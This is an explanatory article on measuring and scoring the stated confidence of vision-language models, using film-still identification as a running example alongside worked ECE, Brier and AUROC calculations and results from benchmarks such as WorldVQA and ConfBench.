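The true-or-false method applies the same idea to a single word. It suits a user who already has a title in mind, but a model may accept a wrong title as readily as a right one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, found that when text-only models rated a supplied answer, their ratings barely distinguished plausible wrong answers from right ones. A sensible precaution is to ask about rival titles too, as Vo and colleagues did with the names of plants and insects. If the model gives *Mockingjay – Part 2* a probability of 0.72 and *The Descent* 0.70, the first figure is little evidence that the film is *Mockingjay – Part 2*.

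The method was poorly calibrated in Tian and colleagues' tests, but *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that it separated right from wrong answers better than the other methods tested when results from five vision-language models were pooled. Both findings can hold because a method can discriminate well between right and wrong answers without being well calibrated. Discrimination was worse in four of the five models when the documents were in Chinese instead of English, which the pooled result obscured.

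### ConfBench: confidence when reading damaged documents

*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (August 2026) introduced ConfBench, which tests both stated confidence and token probabilities on images. The models read invoices for broadcast advertising and extract fields such as the advertiser, the total and the payment terms. Models make too few errors on clean invoices to test calibration properly, so the researchers added stains, folds, scanner streaks, uneven lighting and other damage.

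The test uses 1,346 versions of 75 invoices, which yield more than 70,000 checks of individual fields. The paper lists 20 kinds of damage, but the dataset's description, *FCC Invoices Verified Augmented* (Islam, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), lists 18. The lower figure fits the number of versions better, since 75 times 18 is 1,350. The test covered four proprietary and three open models, with three forms of input.

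Calibration ranged from near-perfect to severely overconfident, depending on the model. Within Anthropic's Claude family, more capable models gave better confidence estimates, but across families a model's size predicted little. Supplying machine-read text alongside the image also improved the estimates. Correcting each model's scores afterwards fixed how high or low they were but did not change their order. This helps a company choose a threshold for human review but not find more of the errors. The paper's summary of its findings does not identify either stated numbers or token probabilities as better overall.

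It does show that the probability of the first token consistently worked better than the average over all tokens, as one would expect if the uncertainty is concentrated where the possible answers diverge. For films, the measure should instead use the first token that separates the candidate titles. *The Hunger Games*, *The Descent* and *The Purge* all begin with "The", so a model could give that token a very high probability without recognising the film.

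Reading an invoice is only partly like naming a film. The advertiser's name is printed on the page, so a model can get it right without having learned about the company. Most errors will come from missing evidence or misperception, and if a smudged digit could be 3 or 8, the model should split the probability between them. With a frame from a film the model never learned, it may give the correct title almost no probability and a similar film a lot. ConfBench is therefore a fair guide for logos with lettering or frames with a title card, but a weak one for ordinary stills.

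### Counting agreement when the answers are titles

To measure sample agreement, the user has to repeat the question in separate conversations, because within one conversation the model can see its earlier answer. The model's random sampling also has to be switched on. The difficult part is deciding which titles count as the same.

Suppose ten replies to the sewer still come out like this:

- three give *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 2*
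- one gives *Mockingjay 2*
- one gives the German title, *Die Tribute von Panem – Mockingjay Teil 2*
- two give *Mockingjay – Part 1*
- one gives *The Hunger Games*
- one gives *The Descent*
- one says it does not know.

Comparing the exact text of the answers gives 30% agreement. Treating alternative titles as one film raises this to 50%, and counting the whole series as one answer raises it to 80%. If the abstention is left out, the 50% becomes 56%, or five of nine. When the question is which film the still comes from, 50% is the right figure, because Part 1 is a different film and the abstention is a sign of uncertainty that should count.

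Remakes cause the opposite problem. *Halloween* is the title of John Carpenter's 1978 film, a 2007 remake and a 2018 sequel, so ten identical replies may not refer to one film. Asking for the title and the year solves most of this. Researchers can then do much of the matching with a film database, which lists each film's alternative titles together. Tian and colleagues used a language model to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, which is more flexible but could treat two parts of a series as the same film. Grading has to use the same matching rule as the count. If the grader accepts only Part 2 but the count groups together answers naming any part of the series, the model will look overconfident because the rules differ.

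The result also describes the question more than any one reply, as Tao and colleagues point out. If the user received *The Descent*, the relevant figure is the one reply in ten that gave that title, not the five that gave another title. Ten samples also give only a rough measure. A model that names a film half the time will name it between three and seven times in about 90% of ten-sample trials. Tian and colleagues found that using 20 samples instead of 10 did not meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration.

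Agreement fails as a measure of confidence when the model makes the same mistake every time. This can happen with questions about misconceptions, because many people repeat the same falsehoods and a model trained on their writing may learn them. GPT-4's ECE for agreement was 0.078 on trivia but 0.445 on misconceptions. The ECE for its stated confidence also rose sharply, from 0.024 to 0.350, so asking for a number does not solve the problem. With film stills, a misleading username or a sequel's familiar actors could also lead the model to repeat a mistake. Cropping out the username and asking again might expose the first kind of mistake, but it would not help with the sequel.

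Agreement among repeated answers can be a better guide than stated confidence when a model's mistakes vary. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found agreement the most reliably calibrated method on text questions that require reasoning, whereas Tian and colleagues found stated numbers better on factual questions. The results may differ because the models are years apart, or because reasoning can go wrong in many ways while a false association tends to produce the same mistake again. Naming a film is closer to the factual questions, so high agreement on a title is weaker evidence that the title is right than low agreement is of error. When the replies mostly disagree, most of them must be wrong or incomplete.

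### How wording can change the answer

A method that works with one prompt may not work with another. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that good calibration in text-only models did not guarantee stable confidence when the prompt's wording changed. Only some of the plausible effects of wording have been studied directly.

Asking for a "best guess" probably leads a model to name a film when it would otherwise have abstained. It might also make the model more likely to report low confidence, since a guess can be poor. Both effects are plausible but unmeasured, and only the second would help the user.

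An example number in the prompt might pull replies towards it. The sample reply in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* uses 80%, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) explains its scale with 0.85. Such numbers make the format clear, but measuring their influence would require testing the same stills with 30%, with 80% and with no example. In a related test in *ViTaB-A*, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered InternVL3.5's average stated confidence on images from 73% to 49%, though its internal confidence figure rose slightly. Qwen3-VL's stated confidence fell only from 81% to 77%. This is evidence that prompts affect stated confidence, but not that models copy an example's number, because worked examples add more to the prompt than a number.

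Letting a model say "I don't know" changes which answers receive a confidence number. Suppose a model would identify 40 of 100 stills correctly and states 80% confidence every time. If it may abstain and does so on 30 stills, two of which it would have got right, it identifies 38 of the remaining 70 correctly. Its overconfidence falls from 40 points to 26, although it still states 80%. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had text-only models answer and state their confidence before deciding whether to commit to the answer or abstain, so the answers they withheld also received a number. The stated numbers predicted that decision substantially better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities showed the opposite pattern. A high number may therefore indicate that the model will commit to a film title more than that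 the title is correct.

When a prompt asks for details as well as a confidence figure, it should specify that the figure applies to the film's title. Otherwise, if a reply gives a film, a character and an actor followed by "80%", the number might refer to the title or to the whole reply. Asking for detail also does not necessarily make the number reflect how clear the picture is. In a small test on 30 image-classification items, *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave specific visual reasons while its stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale, even with noise or obstructions in the picture.

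Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves a model's stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found that prompting chatbots to reason step by step did not help. Tao and colleagues found that newer models trained to reason were better calibrated in reasoning mode and gave over 20% fewer highly overconfident answers on text-only multiple-choice questions. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models were also less overconfident on Vietnamese exam questions shown as images. However, those models were far more accurate (78% against 58% for other closed models), which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

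These studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, which does not show whether it matters if the model gives its number before or after the reasoning. A model writes its reply in order, so only a number given afterwards can draw on details mentioned in the reasoning, such as a recognisable costume. But that number may also rise because the model has just written a persuasive case for the wrong film. Asking for a number before and after the reasoning on the same stills would show which effect is larger.

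## Scoring stated confidence

Researchers score stated confidence by comparing it with whether the model's answers match an answer key. They mostly use expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score, AUROC and the accuracy–coverage curve. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

In this invented test, a model names a film for each of twenty stills and states its confidence in each title.

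| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The model gets ten of the twenty right, an accuracy of 50%, but its average stated confidence is 72.5%. It never abstains, so the question of how to credit "I don't know" does not arise here.

In the formulas below, n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i as a fraction, and cᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong.

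### Four measures on the same twenty stills

**Expected calibration error.** Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins. If bin k holds nₖ answers, with average confidence mₖ and a share aₖ of right answers, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − mₖ|

With one bin for each confidence level, the twenty stills give

(10/20) × |0.60 − 0.95| + (6/20) × |0.50 − 0.70| + (4/20) × |0.25 − 0.20| = 0.175 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.245

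The stated confidence levels are off by 24.5 percentage points on average, mostly because of the answers given at 95%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is lower when a model's stated confidence is closer to how often it is right at that level.

**Brier score.** Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned with weather forecasts, but his score works for any stated probability. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

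Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A right answer at 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, and a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The ten answers at 95% add 3.625 in total, the six at 70% add 1.74 and the four at 20% add 0.76. Dividing the sum of 6.125 by the 20 answers gives a score of 0.306. Lower scores are better, and they come from high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones.

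**AUROC.** Suppose someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher stated confidence, with a tie counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often a person would win a bet on the right answer having the higher number. If R answers are right and F are wrong, and the right answer has the higher confidence in W of the possible pairs and the same confidence in T of them, then

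AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R × F)

Pairing each of the ten right titles with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The right title has the higher confidence in 45 pairs, and 36 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (45 + 18)/100, or 0.63. A value of 1 means that every right title has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the wrong titles tend to have higher confidence.

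AUROC rewards a model only for putting its answers in the right order. If the model had written 3%, 2% and 1% in place of 95%, 70% and 20%, its AUROC would still be 0.63. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve shows the share of right answers a user would keep against the share of wrong ones as the user lowers the confidence required.)

**Accuracy–coverage curve.** A user can decide to keep only answers with a confidence of at least some threshold t. Then

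Coverage(t) = (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ t) / n

Accuracy(t) = (number of right answers with pᵢ ≥ t) / (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ t)

Plotting the two against each other at every threshold gives the curve. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) and some other papers call it selective accuracy.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Accuracy |
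|---|---|---|
| 95% only | 50% | 60% |
| 70% or more | 80% | 56% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

A model scores better on the curve when it gives its mistakes the lowest confidence. The curve is also the easiest of the four measures to act on. A user who keeps only the titles given at 95% confidence discards half the answers, and four in ten of the rest are still wrong. No threshold would work for a user who needs nine in ten answers to be right.

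### A model that says 50% every time

Suppose another model also names ten of the twenty films correctly but states 50% confidence for every title.

| Measure | Varied confidence | Always 50% | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.306 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant model has better ECE and Brier scores, but it has no discrimination, so any confidence threshold keeps all of its answers or none. The varied model's stated confidence is somewhat useful to a user, but anyone who takes its "95%" literally will be badly misled.

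The Brier score can be split to show where each model loses points. *Deep Probability Estimation* does this for predictions that take only a few distinct values, so that mₖ is simply the number the model stated:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (mₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ / n) × aₖ × (1 − aₖ)

*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) calls the first sum calibration and the second refinement. Refinement is low when some groups of answers are nearly all right and others nearly all wrong. The varied model scores 0.074 for calibration and 0.232 for refinement, while the constant model scores 0 and 0.25. The varied model therefore separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better, and it scores worse overall only because its stated confidence is too high.

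Replacing every "95%" with 60%, every "70%" with 50% and every "20%" with 25% would correct the varied model's calibration. Its ECE would fall to 0 and its Brier score to 0.232, which is better than the constant model's. Its AUROC would remain 0.63 because the order of the confidence levels would not change. No such replacement can help the constant model, because its stated confidence would still be the same for every answer.

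Papers need to report calibration and discrimination together, because ECE alone can make an uninformative model look excellent and AUROC alone can hide severe overconfidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for this reason. Tao and colleagues compared 80 language models on text-only questions and found that well-calibrated models were not necessarily good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

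AUROC also depends on which stills are in the test. Suppose that GPT-4o, in Duarte and colleagues' film experiment, had stated a confidence of 70% for every older film and 1% for every newer one, matching its actual success rates on main frames. With equal numbers of each, its AUROC would have been about 0.88, even though its confidence would reflect only the film's age and would not help a user tell which of two answers about older films was more likely to be right. A high AUROC on a mixture of blockbusters and films too recent for the model to know may arise in the same way, so it helps to calculate AUROC within each group as well.

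### Why the Brier score rewards honest numbers

A scoring rule scores a stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can get her best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if any other probability would give her a worse expected score.

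Suppose a person thinks she has a 60% chance of having named a film correctly, and she states a confidence of q. She expects to be right with probability 0.6 and wrong with probability 0.4, so her expected Brier score is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

Stating 60% gives 0.24. Exaggerating to 95% gives 0.3625, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25. The same holds for any belief b, because

b × (1 − q)² + (1 − b) × q² = b × (1 − b) + (q − b)²

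Both sides expand to b − 2bq + q². The term b × (1 − b) does not depend on what she states, and (q − b)² is the extra penalty for stating a value other than b. That penalty is zero only when q equals b, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

A small change to the rule removes this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of scoring by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it. The person who believes 60% would then expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for claiming certainty. Under that rule, anyone whose belief is above 50% can expect the lowest penalty by claiming certainty.

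ECE does not particularly reward honesty either. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly identifying each still in one half of a test and a 10% chance for each still in the other half, and can tell which are which. On a very large test, it would get an ECE of 0 whether it stated 90% and 10% accordingly or 50% for every still. The Brier score favours the first policy, with a score of 0.09 compared with 0.25 for the second.

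This matters even if a language model has no beliefs in the human sense. If developers train it to lower its Brier score, the penalty is smallest when its stated confidence equals its chance of being right, given what it detects in the picture. But this argument assumes that the answer is fixed. As Finlay and colleagues point out, a model trained for calibration alone can get a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. A model that answered *Casablanca* with 0% confidence for twenty stills from other films would have a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. Its AUROC would be undefined, since it would have no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Reports therefore have to include accuracy alongside the other measures.

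The Brier score also makes it hard to compare models that differ in accuracy. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a model that always states its true success rate q scores q × (1 − q). A model that names 10% of films correctly and states 10% confidence every time therefore scores 0.09, far better than either model in the example, even though its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong titles.

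Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two vision-language models don't quite meet this condition even on the same stills, because each is predicting its own success, whereas two weather forecasters are predicting the same rain. One remedy is to compare each model's score with the score it would have got by always stating its own accuracy. The varied model scored 0.306, which is worse than its reference score of 0.25.

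A model that states 50% confidence every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy, because each answer is off by exactly a half. This gives a baseline for judging published improvements. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* that extra training lowered Qwen-VL's Brier score from 0.473 to 0.278 on questions about the attributes of objects in pictures. The gain is large, but the trained model still scored worse than it would have by stating 50% every time.

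### Sampling error

If the model gets six out of ten stills right when it states "95%", its true accuracy at that stated confidence could still be higher or lower than 60%. With another ten stills it might get four right, or eight. By a standard calculation (the Wilson interval), six out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval, but that 95% is unrelated to the 95% the model stated.

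Even so, the ten answers show that the model is overconfident at that level, because the range ends well below 95%. A model that was right 95% of the time would get six or fewer out of ten only about once in a thousand tests. The other two groups show very little. Three out of six is compatible with an accuracy of 19% to 81%, and one out of four with 5% to 70%, so both stated numbers could be accurate.

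The AUROC of 0.63 is just as uncertain. A common approximation gives a range from about 0.40 to 0.86, which includes 0.5, so these twenty stills do not show that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models on text-only tasks, reports such a range for every AUROC. It uses bootstrapping, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the same answers. Any comparison of models on a small set of stills needs similar ranges.

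Chance also inflates ECE. Each gap counts as positive whichever way it points, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. The constant model's perfect score of 0 was partly luck. If it has a 50% chance of being right on every still, it will get exactly ten of twenty right only 18% of the time, and its average ECE over many such tests would be about 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model using the varied model's three confidence levels would average about 0.11 on twenty stills. A good part of the 0.245 could therefore appear without any miscalibration.

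Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this upward bias by simulation. They created a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed the pattern of a real image classifier's, then measured its calibration error on 200 items at a time. Over a million repetitions, the measured error was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for the best-calibrated models, so small tests tend to understate how much better calibrated they are than mediocre ones.

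### How bins change ECE

The answers about the twenty stills use only three confidence levels, so the bins are easy to choose. Most methods based on token probabilities produce a different number for almost every answer, so researchers have to decide where one bin ends and the next begins. They usually use fifteen bins of equal width, though Tao and colleagues used ten.

The number of bins can greatly affect ECE. Putting all twenty stills into one bin compares the average confidence of 72.5% with the accuracy of 50%, for an ECE of 0.225. This is lower than 0.245 because, within a single bin, the slight underconfidence at 20% cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Suppose instead that the twenty numbers differed by tiny amounts, such as 95.1% and 95.2%, and that every answer had its own bin. Each bin's accuracy would be 0 or 1, so the luck of individual answers would count as miscalibration,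 and ECE would rise to about 0.425. For a model whose numbers all fell very close to 50%, the same change would raise ECE from about 0 to about 0.5.

A test with more items can use more bins, but the number of bins should grow slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a best number of bins that grows with the cube root of the number of test items, so doubling the bins takes eight times as many stills. The result gives only the rate of growth, so it can't be used to choose between five and fifteen bins for a test with 500 stills.

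Roelofs and colleagues also found that bins holding equal numbers of answers were consistently less biased than bins of equal width. Equal-count bins work better for image classifiers, whose scores vary continuously, than for stated confidence. If the twenty stills go into four bins of five, the ten answers at 95% have to be split arbitrarily between two bins. Together, those bins contribute 0.175 to ECE if each gets three right answers, but 0.20 if one gets five and the other gets one. When a model uses only a few values, as many do, making each value its own bin and reporting the number of answers in each is simpler.

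Overconfidence on one kind of item can also cancel out underconfidence on another at the same confidence level. In one Portuguese text test, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports a model with an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on items about dates and times. The upward bias of ECE in small groups explains part of that difference, but hardly all of it. A film test could have the same problem. If a model that says "80%" is right about 95% of blockbusters and 65% of obscure films, it would look perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each.

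### How many stills a test needs

The table shows what would happen if the varied model kept the same proportions on larger tests. The last column gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model using the same three levels would get on average through chance alone.

| Stills | Answers at "95%" | Compatible accuracy at "95%" | Compatible AUROC | ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 31–83% | 0.40–0.86 | 0.11 |
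| 200 | 100 | 50–69% | 0.56–0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 57–63% | 0.61–0.65 | 0.01 |

Two hundred stills would be enough to show that this model is badly overconfident and that its confidence is somewhat useful for sorting answers, but not to rank it against a model with an ECE of 0.22.

As a rule of thumb, estimating accuracy at one confidence level to within ten percentage points takes about 100 answers at that level, and estimating it to within five takes about 400. The total number of questions needed depends on how often the model states each confidence level. If it states 90% or more for nine stills in ten, a test needs about 1,000 stills to collect 100 answers below that level. WorldVQA's 3,500 questions are ample for the high end of the scale but may yield few answers at the low end, which are needed to check whether the model is right about 30% of the time when it states 30%.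 A shortage of low-confidence answers also affects single-figure summaries such as WorldVQA's slope, which relates accuracy to stated confidence.

Roelofs and colleagues found stricter sample-size requirements for detecting miscalibration of any shape. With fewer than 500 items, their methods could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 items. Their simulation spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1 and squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the figures do not apply exactly to a model that uses only three or four confidence values. Even so, published ECE differences of one or two points on a few hundred pictures deserve little weight.

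All of these calculations assume that the stills are independent. Frames from the same film are not, because a model that has learned the film is more likely to name every one of them. The 14,000 frames in Duarte and colleagues' dataset come from only 100 films, so they provide much less information about confidence than 14,000 frames from different films would. Bootstrapping by resampling whole films instead of single frames would give more realistic ranges. For a fixed number of stills, it is better to use more films and take one still from each.

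## How stated confidence compares with accuracy on naming tests

WorldVQA, a naming test from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the most direct evidence on whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Moonshot asked five models for a confidence score with every answer, and all five were far too confident. But it had removed the easiest pictures to name, which makes any model look more overconfident than it would on an ordinary mix.

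### How Moonshot AI built the test

Ten annotators deliberately chose both famous and obscure things to name in nine categories, including buildings, artworks, plants, vehicles and logos. The entertainment, media and gaming category accounts for 14.6% of the 3,500 questions, or about 511. One question is "Which film or TV series is this image from?", and another requires the name of a video-game character. Moonshot does not break the category down, so the category's scores are only a rough guide to how well models name films.

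The annotators rejected pictures containing text that would give the answer away. They also compared every picture with two large public collections, LAION and Common Crawl, and replaced near-duplicates with new screenshots from videos. This makes a model less likely to have memorised the picture together with its caption.

Moonshot then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each picture was clear and supported only the listed answer. This may slightly favour Gemini 3 Pro, which Moonshot also tested. Next, a person who had not seen the answer tried each question. If their reply differed from the answer key, Moonshot reviewed the item and removed it if the key was wrong or the picture was ambiguous.

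The next step matters most for calibration. Zhou and colleagues had five leading models, which they do not name, try every question. They discarded the questions that all five got right and randomly thinned out the others in the "easy" group, defined as more than three models right. In the final test, 31% of the questions are easy, 41% are ones that one or two models got right, and 28% are ones that none did. (These definitions leave no place for a question that exactly three models got right.)

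The prompt used to collect confidence scores asked for a detailed answer and a "best guess", followed by a score from 0 to 100%. The prompt for the main accuracy test did not ask for a best guess.

### What the five models stated

The table shows the published calibration results. Accuracy comes from the main test, which did not include Qwen's Thinking version.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Slope | Accuracy ÷ (accuracy + ECE) |
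|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 37.9% | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 44.0% | 0.541 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 42.3% | 0.396 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | – | 64.8% | 0.261 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5% | 69.0% | 0.252 | 0.254 |

Moonshot AI describes the slope as a measure of how sensitively accuracy and confidence move together, with 1 as the ideal. It gives no formula, but the slope appears to be accuracy divided by average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The last column divides accuracy by that sum, and the result is close to the published slope in all four cases. The differences could come from the change of prompt.

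If the slope is just accuracy divided by average confidence, it adds little to ECE. A model that stated 84% confidence for every picture and got 46% right would also have a slope of about 0.55, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear how well the models' confidence separates right from wrong answers on WorldVQA.

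Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases. If its accuracy was the same as in the main test, no more than about 56% of these high-confidence answers were right, even if they included every right answer it gave.

Moonshot concludes that its own model, Kimi K2.5, is the best calibrated of the five. It has the lowest ECE, but its high accuracy accounts for much of this. If a model always stated 100% confidence, its ECE would equal its error rate, which is about 54% for Kimi K2.5 and 76% for GPT-5.1. Kimi K2.5's actual ECE is 16 points below its error rate, while GPT-5.1's is 33 points below. GPT-5.1 often abstained in the main test, but its gap is still 28 points if only attempted answers count. Zhou and colleagues observe that GPT-5.1 was the only model to make real use of low scores. Its confidence may therefore be more informative than Kimi K2.5's, although it recognises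 far fewer things.

### Scores on films and entertainment, and newer models

The entertainment results below are F-scores, which combine how often a model answers with how often its answers are right. The overall score excludes public figures.

| Model | Entertainment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.0 | 37.5 |
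| GPT-5.2 | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.4 | 21.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 8.3 | 18.9 |

Every model here except the top two did worse on entertainment than overall. Moonshot published calibration results only for the test as a whole, but if GPT-5.1 and Qwen were as confident about films and games as about everything else, they were even more overconfident there than their overall ECE suggests. The two Grok models rarely abstained, yet one named only about one in nine of the entertainment items and the other about one in twelve. Moonshot did not publish their confidence scores.

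A company that tests its own model on its own benchmark may unintentionally favour that model. Annotators used Kimi and GPT models to suggest more things to include, which could have tilted the test towards what Kimi knows. The screening could also have affected the scores, because it removed questions that the five screening models got right, and a model outside that group would lose fewer of its own right answers. About 36% of the items are specific to China, but that cannot fully explain Kimi K2.5's score, since Qwen also comes from a Chinese developer and did poorly.

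Results from another company suggest Moonshot did not treat its rivals unfairly. ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of TikTok's parent company, reports 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-5.4, close to Moonshot's figures for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro scored 49.9%.

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi team published scores on a version of WorldVQA called "WorldVQA ForceAnswer" (Kimi, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 56.7%, ahead of Kimi K3 (51.0%), GPT-5.6 Sol (41.8%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (39.1%). Judging by the name, models had to answer every question, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

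Neither company published calibration figures for the newer models. Better accuracy would narrow the gap if stated confidence stayed the same, but confidence may also have changed. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found a higher hallucination rate in Kimi K3 than in its predecessor. This result did not come from a naming test, but it is a reason not to assume that a more accurate model is also better at recognising its limits.

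### How removing easy pictures widens the gap

Zhou and colleagues call the models' overconfidence severe. The way the researchers selected questions accounts for part of the measured overconfidence, because it would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence for each of 100 pictures and names 80 correctly. If all five screening models also name the same 50 of those 80 correctly, the test drops those 50 pictures. The model is right on 30 of the 50 that remain, or 60%, so it looks overconfident by 20 points, although its confidence matched its accuracy on the full set.

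If the models were well calibrated on the original pictures, Moonshot would have had to discard most of those pictures to produce the published results. Kimi K2.5's average confidence was about 84%, so if it were calibrated, it would have got about 16 in 100 of the original pictures wrong. On WorldVQA it got about 54 in 100 wrong. Discarding pictures could explain the whole difference only if Moonshot removed about 70 of every 100, all of them ones that Kimi K2.5 named correctly. For the answers that Gemini 3 Pro gave at 95% confidence or more, the figure is at least 89 of every 100.

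Moonshot does not say how many pictures it discarded. Losses of that size seem unlikely, especially for Gemini 3 Pro, because the annotators meant to include obscure things. The selection of pictures probably explains a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it.

Dang and colleagues measured the effect of a milder selection on VMMU, their set of Vietnamese exam questions. They removed the 497 of 2,548 questions that five models had all answered correctly without the picture, and average accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.8%. If the models' confidence had stayed the same, the removal would have added about four points to their apparent overconfidence. WorldVQA's selection probably had a larger effect per question removed, because it was based on answers given with the picture.

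Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. If the key is wrong for an item, all five screening models will appear to fail it, and it will end up in the hardest group. Zhou and colleagues had people review every item in that group a second time, which should have caught most such errors.

The published ECE is therefore a poor estimate of how overconfident these models are on pictures in general. It still shows a weakness, because a model that could reliably tell what it recognises would state lower confidence on hard pictures. Zhou and colleagues found that the harder items tended to have rarer names in a large collection of web text, and a model might be able to detect that kind of unfamiliarity. The hard mix may also be closer to what people ask about, since someone who posts a film still usually doesn't recognise it, which is less likely with a very famous film.

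### Confidence that stays the same on harder questions

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* shows more directly how models respond to difficulty. Its main comparison tests ten models on university-level questions about images, questions about educational videos, visual maths problems and short factual questions about pictures.

The paper reports accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, and for a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, it exceeds accuracy by the ECE. The table therefore gives an estimate of average confidence for GPT-4.1, because the paper found models of its type systematically overconfident, and a possible range for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

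| Test | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions, perception | 75% | about 97% | 75% | 67–82% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65% | about 97% | 74% | 69–78% |
| Video questions, comprehension | 62% | about 97% | 71% | 66–76% |
| MathVista | 48% | about 96% | 50% | 26–74% |
| MathVision | 43% | about 97% | 56% | 45–67% |
| Video questions, adaptation | 41% | about 96% | 42% | 32–51% |

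GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 75% to 41% while its confidence hardly changed. For a model like this, removing easy questions raises expected calibration error (ECE) by nearly as much as accuracy falls, so ECE mainly measures how hard the test is. In contrast, o3's average confidence must have dropped from at least 69% on MMMU-Pro to at most 51% on the hardest video questions.

The short factual questions in the Visual SimpleQA test are the most like naming tasks. On these, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini had almost the same accuracy (67.1% and 66.5%). Their expected calibration errors (ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) were 0.275 and 0.069, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. The ECE of o3 was 0.085, compared with 0.145 for the older reasoning model o1. These figures cover only the questions the models attempted.

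The paper attributes the better results of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to use images within their reasoning. Most other reasoning models work through a problem only in text. Another experiment in the paper, which presented the same problems as text and as pictures, supports this explanation. o3 was only slightly better calibrated than o1 on the text versions (0.081 against 0.109) but much better calibrated on the pictures (0.037 against 0.265). If o3 were more cautious about everything, its advantage should have been similar in both formats.

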